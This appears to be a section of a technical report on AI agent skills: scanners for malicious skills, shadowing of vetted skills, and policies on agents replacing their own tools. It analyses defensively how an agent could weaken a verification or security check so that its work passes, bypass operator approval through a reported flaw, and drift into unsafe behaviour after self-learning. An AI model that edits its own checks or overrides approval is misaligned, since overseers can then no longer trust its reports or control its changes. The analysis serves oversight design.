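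*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that uses a small local model to detect deliberately malicious skills. The scanner first uses fixed rules to find suspicious behaviour in a skill's files, such as network connections or hidden text. The model reads `SKILL.md` to infer the skill's purpose and the abilities it should need, then judges whether the behaviour fits that purpose.

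The table shows their results on MalSkillBench, a benchmark of 7,944 skills, and on 456 skills from public registries, 157 of which researchers had confirmed as malicious.

| Scanner | False alarms, MalSkillBench | Malicious skills missed, MalSkillBench | False alarms, public registries | Malicious skills missed, public registries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillLite | 5.1% | 13.2% | 4.8% | 26.3% |
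| AI-Infra-Guard | 23.0% | 8.9% | 16.7% | 12.7% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 46.0% | 9.3% | 26.4% | 18.5% |
| Skill Vetter | 51.1% | 11.8% | 23.8% | 10.8% |
| SkillWard | 0.8% | 39.3% | 0.3% | 92.9% |

SkillLite has the best balance between catching malicious skills and avoiding false alarms, but it missed about one in four malicious skills from the registries. SkillWard raised very few false alarms on the registry skills because it rarely flagged anything. The researchers ran the competing tools on the same small model as SkillLite where possible, so some of them might do better with a stronger model.

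About a third of the registry test set was malicious, but its 157 malicious skills came from a survey of 98,380 skills, of which researchers had confirmed only 0.16% as malicious. If SkillLite kept the same error rates across that whole collection, it would catch about 116 malicious skills and raise about 4,700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 40 would be correct. Malicious skills can be much more common during an attack. Ou and colleagues cite a Cisco estimate that a single campaign planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry.

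These scanners can also pass a replacement because nothing in it looks wrong. In the earlier example of two `deploy` skills, the project's copy contains no malware, and a deployment skill needs network access and permission to run commands. The copy is harmful because it omits the confirmation step, and a scanner can't detect that omission without comparing it with the vetted copy.

SkillLite infers a skill's purpose from its `SKILL.md`. Whoever wrote the replacement also wrote that file, and can make a behaviour seem normal by describing it as part of the skill's job. Ou and colleagues report that the malicious skills they missed in the registry test mainly had risky behaviour that could seem consistent with the stated purpose. A reviewer would learn more from a list of differences between the original and the replacement than from a second scan of the replacement.

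### Collision reports at load

When an agent builds its table of skills, it already has the information needed to report a collision. It only has to record the copy it discards. Three products do this, with different levels of visibility:

| Product | Type of message | When it appears | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Warning or information, depending on the folders | When it looks for skills, if something has changed | The two locations, the number of skills affected and up to three names |
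| mcp-methods | Information | Once, at startup | The skill's name, the file in use and the copy it replaced |
| Deep Agents Code | Debug | When it merges skills from several sources | Each replacement |

OpenClaw issues a warning when a workspace or project skill overrides a bundled one. It reports most other collisions as information only, and reports nothing if the two copies have identical contents. It does not repeat a message until the contents, the skills' declared details or the set of colliding skills changes. Users can still miss a replacement, because a warning names at most three skills even if a project overrides five, and because a personal skill or one the agent wrote can override a bundled skill without causing a warning.

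The message from mcp-methods is easier to act on because it gives the winning file's path. The program resolves skills only at startup, so one message covers the whole run. Its developers intend the message for operators who have written their own skill and want to know why the agent still follows the old one. It would also show them that an unexpected skill had taken over.

Deep Agents Code, LangChain's coding agent, gives its bundled skills the lowest precedence. A user or project skill therefore replaces any bundled skill with the same name, and the only record of the replacement is in the debug log. Programs usually hide debug messages unless a developer turns them on, so the log can help someone who already suspects a problem, but most users will never see it.

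Deep Agents Code has a more visible check for links. If a skill's folder links to a location outside the trusted folders, the agent asks the user to approve the real location and saves it. If the link later points elsewhere, the agent refuses to read the skill and asks again. This detects a change in where a skill comes from, but it doesn't help the user choose between two skills with the same name.

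A program that stops at the first match can't report competing copies. Such reports also miss cases where no competing copy exists, such as when someone edits the vetted file or adds a similar skill under another name.

### Records of what actually loaded

Monitoring software on Windows can record an event each time a process loads a library, including the library's path and hash. These are called image-load events because Windows calls a loaded program or library an "image". They show which file the search found, so investigators don't have to reconstruct the search order.

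Elastic's detection rule *Potential Masquerading as System32 DLL* checks such events every five minutes and raises an alert if a library has the name of a standard Windows DLL but is unsigned or signed by a company other than Microsoft. This works because Microsoft signs all the genuine files. The rule can't detect the replacement of another company's library, and most skills have no signature.

Kaspersky uses a machine-learning model for the same purpose. The model needs the paths and hashes of both the program and the library, which it combines with the company's online records about known files. It grades each library as unconfirmed, suspicious or confirmed malicious. Customers can apply it to every library that loads or only to events that another rule has already flagged. Checking every library takes more computing power but also lets them search old records.

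An early version of the model raised too many false alarms. Kaspersky had labelled an event as DLL hijacking if a legitimate program loaded a malicious library. But some Windows programs, such as `svchost`, exist mainly to load libraries, so the label also covered events that weren't hijacking. The results improved after the company limited the label to malware families known to hijack DLLs. During a trial with customers, the model found several real attacks.

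Both methods look for signs of malware, so neither is likely to raise an alert if a program loads an old or unsuitable library from an honest developer. To detect that, a company would have to compare the loaded file's hash with its own record of what the program should use.

A similar log for an agent would record the name the user or model requested, the path of the skill that loaded and a hash of its contents. Existing records often contain less. StepSecurity's inventory, for example, shows how often Claude Code has used a skill but not which version it used. The log would also have to include ordinary file reads, because models sometimes open a skill that the agent has removed from its list.

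A log also comes too late to prevent the first mistake, unlike the first-read guard that Yan and colleagues tested. But it can show which tasks used the wrong file, so that someone can check their results.

### How many alerts a reviewer must read

Most collisions are harmless, so a detector that reports them all may hide the few harmful ones. In a hypothetical example, a company's machines have 2,000 collisions between skill names, of which 4 are harmful. In 1,200 cases the two copies are identical. A reviewer needs five minutes to read each alert.

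| When the detector raises an alert | Alerts | Harmful cases found | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every collision | 2,000 | 4 | 167 hours |
| If the contents differ | 800 | 4 | 67 hours |
| If the contents differ and an unvetted copy replaces a vetted one | 60 | 3 | 5 hours |
| As in the previous row, unless someone has approved that exact override | 15 | 3 | 1 hour 15 minutes |

If the detector reports every collision, the reviewer has to read 500 alerts for each harmful case. Ignoring identical copies is safe if the hash covers the whole skill, but it still leaves 200. Limiting alerts to vetted names reduces this to 20, and recording approved overrides reduces it to 5.

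The formula for the share of alerts that are harmful explains the difference:

harmful share = (h × s) / (h × s + (1 − h) × f)

Here *h* is the share of all collisions that are harmful (0.2% in the example), *s* is the share of harmful collisions that cause an alert, and *f* is the share of harmless collisions that do. Reporting every collision makes both *s* and *f* 100%, so the share of alerts that are harmful is also 0.2%. Alerting only on vetted names lowers *s* to 75% and *f* to about 2.9%, which raises the harmful share of alerts to 5%. Harmless collisions are so common that reducing false alarms affects this share much more than missing one harmful case does.

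That missed case still matters. For example, a project skill might replace a developer's personal `deploy`, which the company never vetted. The company could log these other collisions without routinely reviewing them, so that an investigator can search the log after something goes wrong.

With SkillLite's error rates on skills from public registries, a content scanner would produce about 41 alerts for the 800 new copies, compared with 60 alerts for vetted names. About 3 of the 41 would be for harmful copies. But those error rates come from tests on malicious skills, so the scanner might miss all four harmful copies if they merely leave out a safety step. Alerts for vetted names don't depend on what the new copy contains.

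OpenClaw's collision warnings come close to the rule for vetted names, since they ignore identical copies and focus on bundled skills. But they don't cover skills that a company has reviewed itself, and they still flag approved overrides. To get down to 15 alerts, the company would need its own list of vetted names and approved hashes.

Someone would also have to keep that list up to date. Li and colleagues found that 43% of the skills on ClawHub released a new version within six months. If the 45 approved overrides in the example changed at the same rate, about 19 would need another review in that time.

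## Whether an agent may replace its own tools

Anyone who keeps a list of approved overrides has to decide how to treat replacements written by the agent. Such a replacement may repair a fault that nobody else had time to fix, but it may also change a tool that people rely on to check the agent's work. Claude Code and OpenClaw both let an agent's own skills replace bundled ones, and OpenClaw changed its approval rules for such skills several times in 2026.

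### The check that Claude Code records

Claude Code's bundled `/verify` skill tests a change by running the application. It can save the steps that worked in a project skill, which then replaces the bundled one. For a simple project, the bundled skill can determine how to run the application from files such as the README. Anthropic warns that this becomes unreliable if the application needs more than a standard launch, for example if it requires a database or a multi-step build.

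The bundled `/verify` runs only when a user invokes it. But if a project skill called `verify`, such as the recorded one, exists when a session starts, Claude Code instructs the model to run that skill right before each commit, except for changes to documentation or tests. A personal or organisation-wide skill of that name has the same effect, but plugin skills and skills from a claude.ai account don't. The model must also have permission to invoke the skill, and the user must have left Claude Code's built-in Git instructions on.

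Text that the agent wrote in one session can therefore become the routine check on its commits in the next. This may well help a project, since the bundled skill alone doesn't trigger this instruction. But the recorded check may be weaker. The bundled skill confirms a change in the running application, "without falling back to tests or type checks". A recording with only the build and start commands would omit that requirement.

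According to Anthropic, Claude edits the recorded file only when the file caused a run to go wrong, for example because a command failed or a step was missing. But a command can fail because the file is out of date or because the new code is broken. If the agent mistakes a bug in the code for an outdated file, it changes the check and leaves the bug. A team that keeps the file in its repository can catch such an edit during code review.

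### OpenClaw's approval policy in 2026

OpenClaw's Skill Workshop manages the skills an agent writes for itself, called learned skills. Since September, each agent has had its own folder for them, one level above the bundled skills in precedence. OpenClaw's *How Skill Workshop works* states that the Workshop never changes skills from other sources, and that the loading order determines which skill is used when several have the same name. A learned skill can therefore be used in place of a bundled skill without changing the bundled skill's file.

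The table gives the default settings at five points in the year.

| When | Learning without a request | Approval before a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| May | Off, like the whole feature | Required |
| June | Off | Required |
| July | Off | Not required when the agent applies a proposal |
| September | On | Not required |
| November | On | Not required, but users can undo each change |

In May the Workshop was an experimental plugin. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* advised against automatic changes if the agent worked on untrusted input, often handled hostile web pages or email, or shared its skills with a large team.

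OpenClaw's June announcement, *Skill Workshop*, explained why a person should review each draft. A user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does later work. The agent wrote its draft in `PROPOSAL.md`, which OpenClaw didn't load as a skill. According to that month's manual page, also titled *Skill Workshop*, the default policy was "pending", so OpenClaw asked the operator for approval when an agent tried to apply a draft. Approved skills went into the workspace folder, which has the highest precedence.

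By mid-July the default policy was "auto", which removed that request. Self-learning, in which OpenClaw looks for lessons in finished work without being asked, was still off. If an operator turned it on, a person had to apply its suggestions, according to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*.

OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes describe the approval requests as "redundant". They were redundant when a user had just told the agent to apply a draft, but not when the agent chose to apply one itself. The same release turned on self-learning for new installations and for users who had never chosen a setting. Self-learning could suggest improvements to skills that people had written, but couldn't rewrite them.

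Users had the least protection in September. A background review could edit learned skills directly, and OpenClaw saved no earlier version to restore. OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings* told users to rely on backups. Skills that a user requested still began as proposals, but the agent could apply them without a further prompt, according to OpenClaw's *Chat and CLI authoring*.

An unofficial guide, *Skill Workshop* (2026), dates the next change to a test release published on 15 October. That release removed proposals and saved the previous version before every change. Upgrading would switch off self-learning for users who had chosen to review proposals.

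By late November OpenClaw had brought back an option to have background reviews save drafts instead of changing skills, but it is off by default. In the default mode, a review runs after a conversation has accumulated ten model iterations and makes at most one change, which applies immediately. A notice then appears in OpenClaw's control interface with a button to undo the change, according to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*. Notices in chat channels are off by default, so someone who uses the agent only through a chat app may not see one.

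OpenClaw keeps the ten most recent versions of each learned skill, according to its November manual page, *Skill Workshop*. A security scanner also blocks a change if it finds a critical problem, such as a password in the text. But the allowlists that operators use to limit an agent's skills do not apply to learned skills, which the agent writes for itself.

The approval step also had a security flaw while the Workshop was still a plugin. OpenClaw's documentation stated that, under the "pending" policy, an agent's request to apply a skill immediately would only add the skill to the queue. GitLab's *GHSA-cqwv-9qjx-vxw2* (2026) reports that such a request could take effect anyway, letting the agent's input override the operator's setting. GitLab rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.3, and OSV's *CVE-2026-53808* (2026) gives it 6.0. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.6. GitLab's entry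 doesn't report an attack.

### Reasons to allow it

An agent can learn things about a project that the maker of a bundled skill could not have known. An O'Reilly article on agent skills gives the example of a deployment checklist that includes a team's own rollback checks and the three chat channels to notify, in order. An agent that has just carried out the procedure with a developer's corrections knows these details. If it can't save the procedure, the developer has to explain it again next time.

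Agents can also repair tools quickly. When an OpenClaw agent runs into an error in a learned skill, it can correct the faulty step during the same turn. If the user had to wait for a new release of the product, the same error would recur in every run until then.

People may not keep up with reviews. OpenClaw's optional review mode holds up to 50 drafts for each agent and saves nothing new while 50 are waiting, so an operator who never reads the drafts unintentionally stops background learning. Approving every draft unread still involves the delay of a review but gives little of its benefit.

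Finally, shadowing is easy to reverse, because deleting the agent's version brings back the vetted copy. If the product saves earlier versions of the agent's skill, a user can also restore one of those.

### Reasons to forbid it

Approval of the bundled skill doesn't cover the agent's version unless the approver knew the agent would write one and accepted that. Anthropic has accepted this for `/verify`, but a company that reviewed the bundled skill before letting its developers use it may not have.

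A mistake in a skill also lasts longer than a mistake in an answer. If an agent reads a web page with bad advice, follows it, and saves the procedure as a skill, later sessions will repeat the advice without opening the page, and nobody reviewing those sessions will see where it came from. OpenClaw's May warning about hostile web pages and email is consistent with this concern.

Users can't undo a change that nobody notices, and in Yan and colleagues' experiment, when one skill replaced another, the agent almost never named the skill it had used. OpenClaw's notices help with this. However, restoring the earlier file doesn't reverse what the agent did with the faulty one, such as sending customers the wrong invoice. After ten further changes, OpenClaw may also have discarded the version the user wants back.

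These objections apply most strongly to a tool that checks the agent's own work. A faulty formatter usually produces visibly odd code, but a pass from a faulty check looks the same as a correct pass. An agent trying to finish a task may see the check report a failure, conclude in good faith that the check is out of date, and weaken it.

### Biba's integrity rule

Kenneth Biba, a researcher at MITRE, devised a rule in the 1970s to stop unreliable information from corrupting reliable information. It gives every file and every program an integrity level, which represents how far people can trust it. In its strict form, the rule has two main conditions:

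- a program may write to a file only if level(program) ≥ level(file)
- a program may read a file only if level(file) ≥ level(program)

Suppose vetted skills have level 2, the agent has level 1, and web pages have level 0. The write condition stops the agent from editing a vetted skill, but the read condition also stops it from reading web pages, which would make many agents useless. A looser version of the rule lets the agent read a page but then lowers the agent, and anything it writes afterwards, to level 0.

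Shadowing satisfies the write condition because the agent creates a new skill at its own level and leaves the vetted file unchanged. A level 2 process, such as a trusted release procedure, violates Biba's rule if it later requests `verify` and receives the agent's file. Write protection on the vetted skill therefore enforces only half of the rule. To enforce the other half, a resolver would have to check each candidate's level and reject any below that of the trusted process requesting it. Claude Code and OpenClaw instead rank skills by location, and both put the agent's version above the bundled one.

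The rule is less restrictive for a formatter. Code that an agent wrote itself already has a low level, and a person has to review it before anyone should trust it. Formatting that code with a tool at the same level doesn't lower it further.

Under Biba's rule, a file's level depends on its origin, which is a poor guide to whether the file works. An agent's correct repair stays at level 1, below a broken vetted skill at level 2. The repair can be used only after someone with authority examines it and raises its level. The rule therefore supports a review step for trusted tools, but not a complete ban on skills that agents write.

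### Separation of duty

Separation of duty is an older principle from accounting that divides a sensitive task so that no one person controls every step. For example, an employee who requests a payment may not also approve it, so an error or fraud has to get past at least two people. Clark and Wilson applied the principle to computer security in 1987. In their version, a person who writes or certifies a procedure may not also run it on real data.

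With `/verify`, an agent can write code, write the check for that code and then run the check. A team can separate these roles by requiring a person to review changes to the recorded skill, ideally apart from the code that the skill will check. The June version of Skill Workshop separated roles by default, because the agent wrote the draft and an operator approved it. Under the "auto" policy, the agent could both write and approve the draft.

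A second model can fill one of the roles only if it is reasonably independent. OpenClaw has a daily procedure that shortens one overlong learned skill. One model call rewrites the skill, and another checks each original rule to see whether the rewrite dropped or weakened it. If problems remain after one repair attempt, OpenClaw keeps the original. This check is useful, but the agent's main model makes both calls, so it may miss the same problem twice.

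Separation of duty shows more clearly than Biba's rule which tools to protect. It lets an agent replace a formatter, as long as something else checks the result, but it doesn't let the agent replace that check. Its weakness is that it depends on a second person checking properly, which becomes less likely as requests pile up.

### How good agent-written skills are

Replacement makes the most sense if agents write good skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and software engineering. Each task came with skills that people had selected or written for that general kind of problem, and an automatic test checked whether the agent succeeded. Across 18 combinations of agent and model, these skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

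For three of the combinations, the agent also had to write its own skills before the task and then work with only those. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, compared with having no skills.

| Agent and model | Curated skills | Skills the agent wrote | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 | 26.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 | 31.0 |
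| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 | 36.3 |

The last column matters most for shadowing because it estimates the loss if an agent's skill displaced a good curated one. It probably overstates the loss for a typical bundled skill, which is more general than skills selected for a particular benchmark task.

Li and colleagues found three causes in the records of the runs. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, and sometimes writing them took effort away from the task. In other cases the agent used a skill that was wrong but confidently worded, which is the only one of the three causes that concerns the quality of the text.

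The test also differs from what Claude Code and OpenClaw do. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents wrote their skills after seeing the task and used them immediately. They had no experience of doing the work. Claude Code's `/verify` records steps that have already succeeded, and OpenClaw's agents save a procedure after difficult work. O'Reilly's article describes an engineer who repeated the test with skills drawn from real debugging sessions and got much better results, though it doesn't give his figures.

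Other results also show that the method matters. *SoK* (2026) summarises an earlier version of the benchmark, in which agents scored only 1.3 points lower with skills they had written than with no skills. Skills optimised automatically by the method in *Skill∞* (2026) reached a pass rate of 60.7% on *SkillsBench* tasks, compared with 56.4% for curated skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills that the agent simply wrote for itself. Machines can therefore write better skills than people, but simply asking an agent to write one does not reliably produce a better skill.

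Curated skills aren't always helpful either. In the earlier version of the benchmark, agents did worse on 16 of 84 tasks with skills than without them. A ban on replacing skills would keep the harmful ones in use, but it is hard to know which replacements are improvements. A benchmark has an automatic test for each task, but many real projects have no such tests, and a skill for checking other work is especially hard to test.

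### Safety in agents that change themselves

Pass rates don't show whether an agent remains safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that improve themselves by changing their model, memory, tools or way of working. It uses "misevolution" for changes that lead to unintended harm, even without an attacker.

One experiment resembles skill writing. A coding agent worked on a set of ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarised the strategies that had worked. The researchers then gave the same, unmodified model requests for harmful code, with and without those summaries. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the summaries and 54.4% with them, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

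Shao and colleagues also gave models records of past cases in which an action had earned good feedback. A customer-service agent, for example, could learn that refunds please customers and then offer them to people who hadn't asked. In over 60% of the test cases, leading models chose the action with the best record even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers wrote the 40 cases to test for this behavior, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in normal use. The danger for a checking tool is similar, because developers tend to be happier with an agent whose work passes its checks.

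In Shao and colleagues' study, agents that made and reused their own tools produced ones with potential vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases. They also failed to reject nearly 93% of malicious tools from outside. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how a flaw spreads when an agent stores a tool that it made or found online, then retrieves it for later tasks that seem similar.

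None of this work shows an agent deciding to replace a vetted tool with its own when no instruction or product feature called for it. *SkillsBench* told its agents to write skills. Shao and colleagues' tool experiments concerned vulnerabilities and malicious code. The Workshop advisory describes a faulty approval check but doesn't report that an agent exploited it. The closest documented case is `/verify`, which Anthropic designed so that when a user asks for a check, the agent also leaves behind a replacement skill. These sources don't settle whether unprompted replacement has happened elsewhere.

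### Five policies for a formatter and a security check

Suppose a team has two vetted skills. `format` tidies code layout, and `security-check` blocks any commit that contains a password. After an update to the programming language, `format` stops with an error. Around the same time, `security-check` blocks a commit because of a fake password in the test files.

An agent writes new versions of its formatter and its security check. The new formatter works. The new security check gets rid of a false alarm by skipping the test folder, so it misses a real password that a developer accidentally leaves there a week later.

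| Policy | What happens to the formatter | What happens to the security check |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid replacement | It stays broken until a person repairs it | It raises the false alarm again, but catches the real password |
| Allow new names only | The agent's version works under another name | The vetted version still runs and catches the real password |
| Propose and approve | It works once a person approves the new version | The reviewer may notice the skipped folder |
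| Apply with undo | It works immediately | It misses the real password unless someone has already restored the old version |
| Protect only checking tools | It works immediately | The vetted version runs until a person approves a change |

**Forbidding replacement** is the simplest policy to enforce, and it suits a company that must be able to say exactly which instructions its agents follow. However, each fault in a tool then remains until a person fixes it. Developers who see the same false alarm every day may also start to ignore the check.

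**Allowing only new names** prevents an agent's skill from taking the name of a vetted one. Claude Code's `/run-skill-generator` works this way. It records how to build and start a project in a separate skill whose name begins with `run-`, and the bundled `/verify` then follows those steps. The agent adds its knowledge of the project, but Anthropic's text still defines what counts as verification.

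A new skill can displace an installed one even under a different name if the model chooses skills by their descriptions. In Yan and colleagues' study, the second skill usually had a different name, yet the model still used it instead of the installed one in some runs. The commit process should therefore call the vetted file for the security check directly rather than let the model choose.

**Proposing and approving** works best when the reviewer can see exactly what changed. OpenClaw shows a draft for an existing learned skill as a list of differences from the current version. When a draft would replace a bundled skill, the useful comparison would be with the bundled text. In the example, the reviewer would then see a new line that skips the test folder. A reviewer who read only the agent's version might not realise that the original searched every folder.

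Whether a review is worth the time depends on the tool. A rough test is to review a change if

p × d × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the change is harmful, *d* is the chance that the reviewer would notice, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a review takes 10 minutes. If one formatter change in ten is bad, a reviewer would notice 80% of the bad ones, and each costs 30 minutes to put right, review saves an average of 2.4 minutes and isn't worth it. If only one change in 50 to the security check is bad and a reviewer would notice half of those, but a leaked password costs 200 hours of work, review saves an average of two hours.

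**Applying changes with undo** reduces *L* for the formatter, because the team can restore the old version and reformat the code. It reduces *L* much less for the security check, because restoring the old check doesn't make a published password secret again, and the team may not learn that the check was faulty until someone has used the password. OpenClaw's current default treats all learned skills alike, so it fits the formatter better than the security check.

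**Protecting only checking tools** follows most directly from separation of duty, and avoids most of the delay that a complete ban would cause. The team has to decide which tools are checks, and the answer can change. For example, `format` becomes a check if the team starts rejecting commits with untidy code, and Claude Code's recorded `verify` skill becomes one once the model has instructions to run it before each commit.

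The protection also has to cover more than the skill's own file. If `security-check` reads a list of folders to ignore, an agent that can edit the list can change the result without replacing the skill. It could do the same by editing a script the check runs or the search path used to find that script. The team would need to keep all of these where the agent can't write, and let the agent suggest changes for a person to make.
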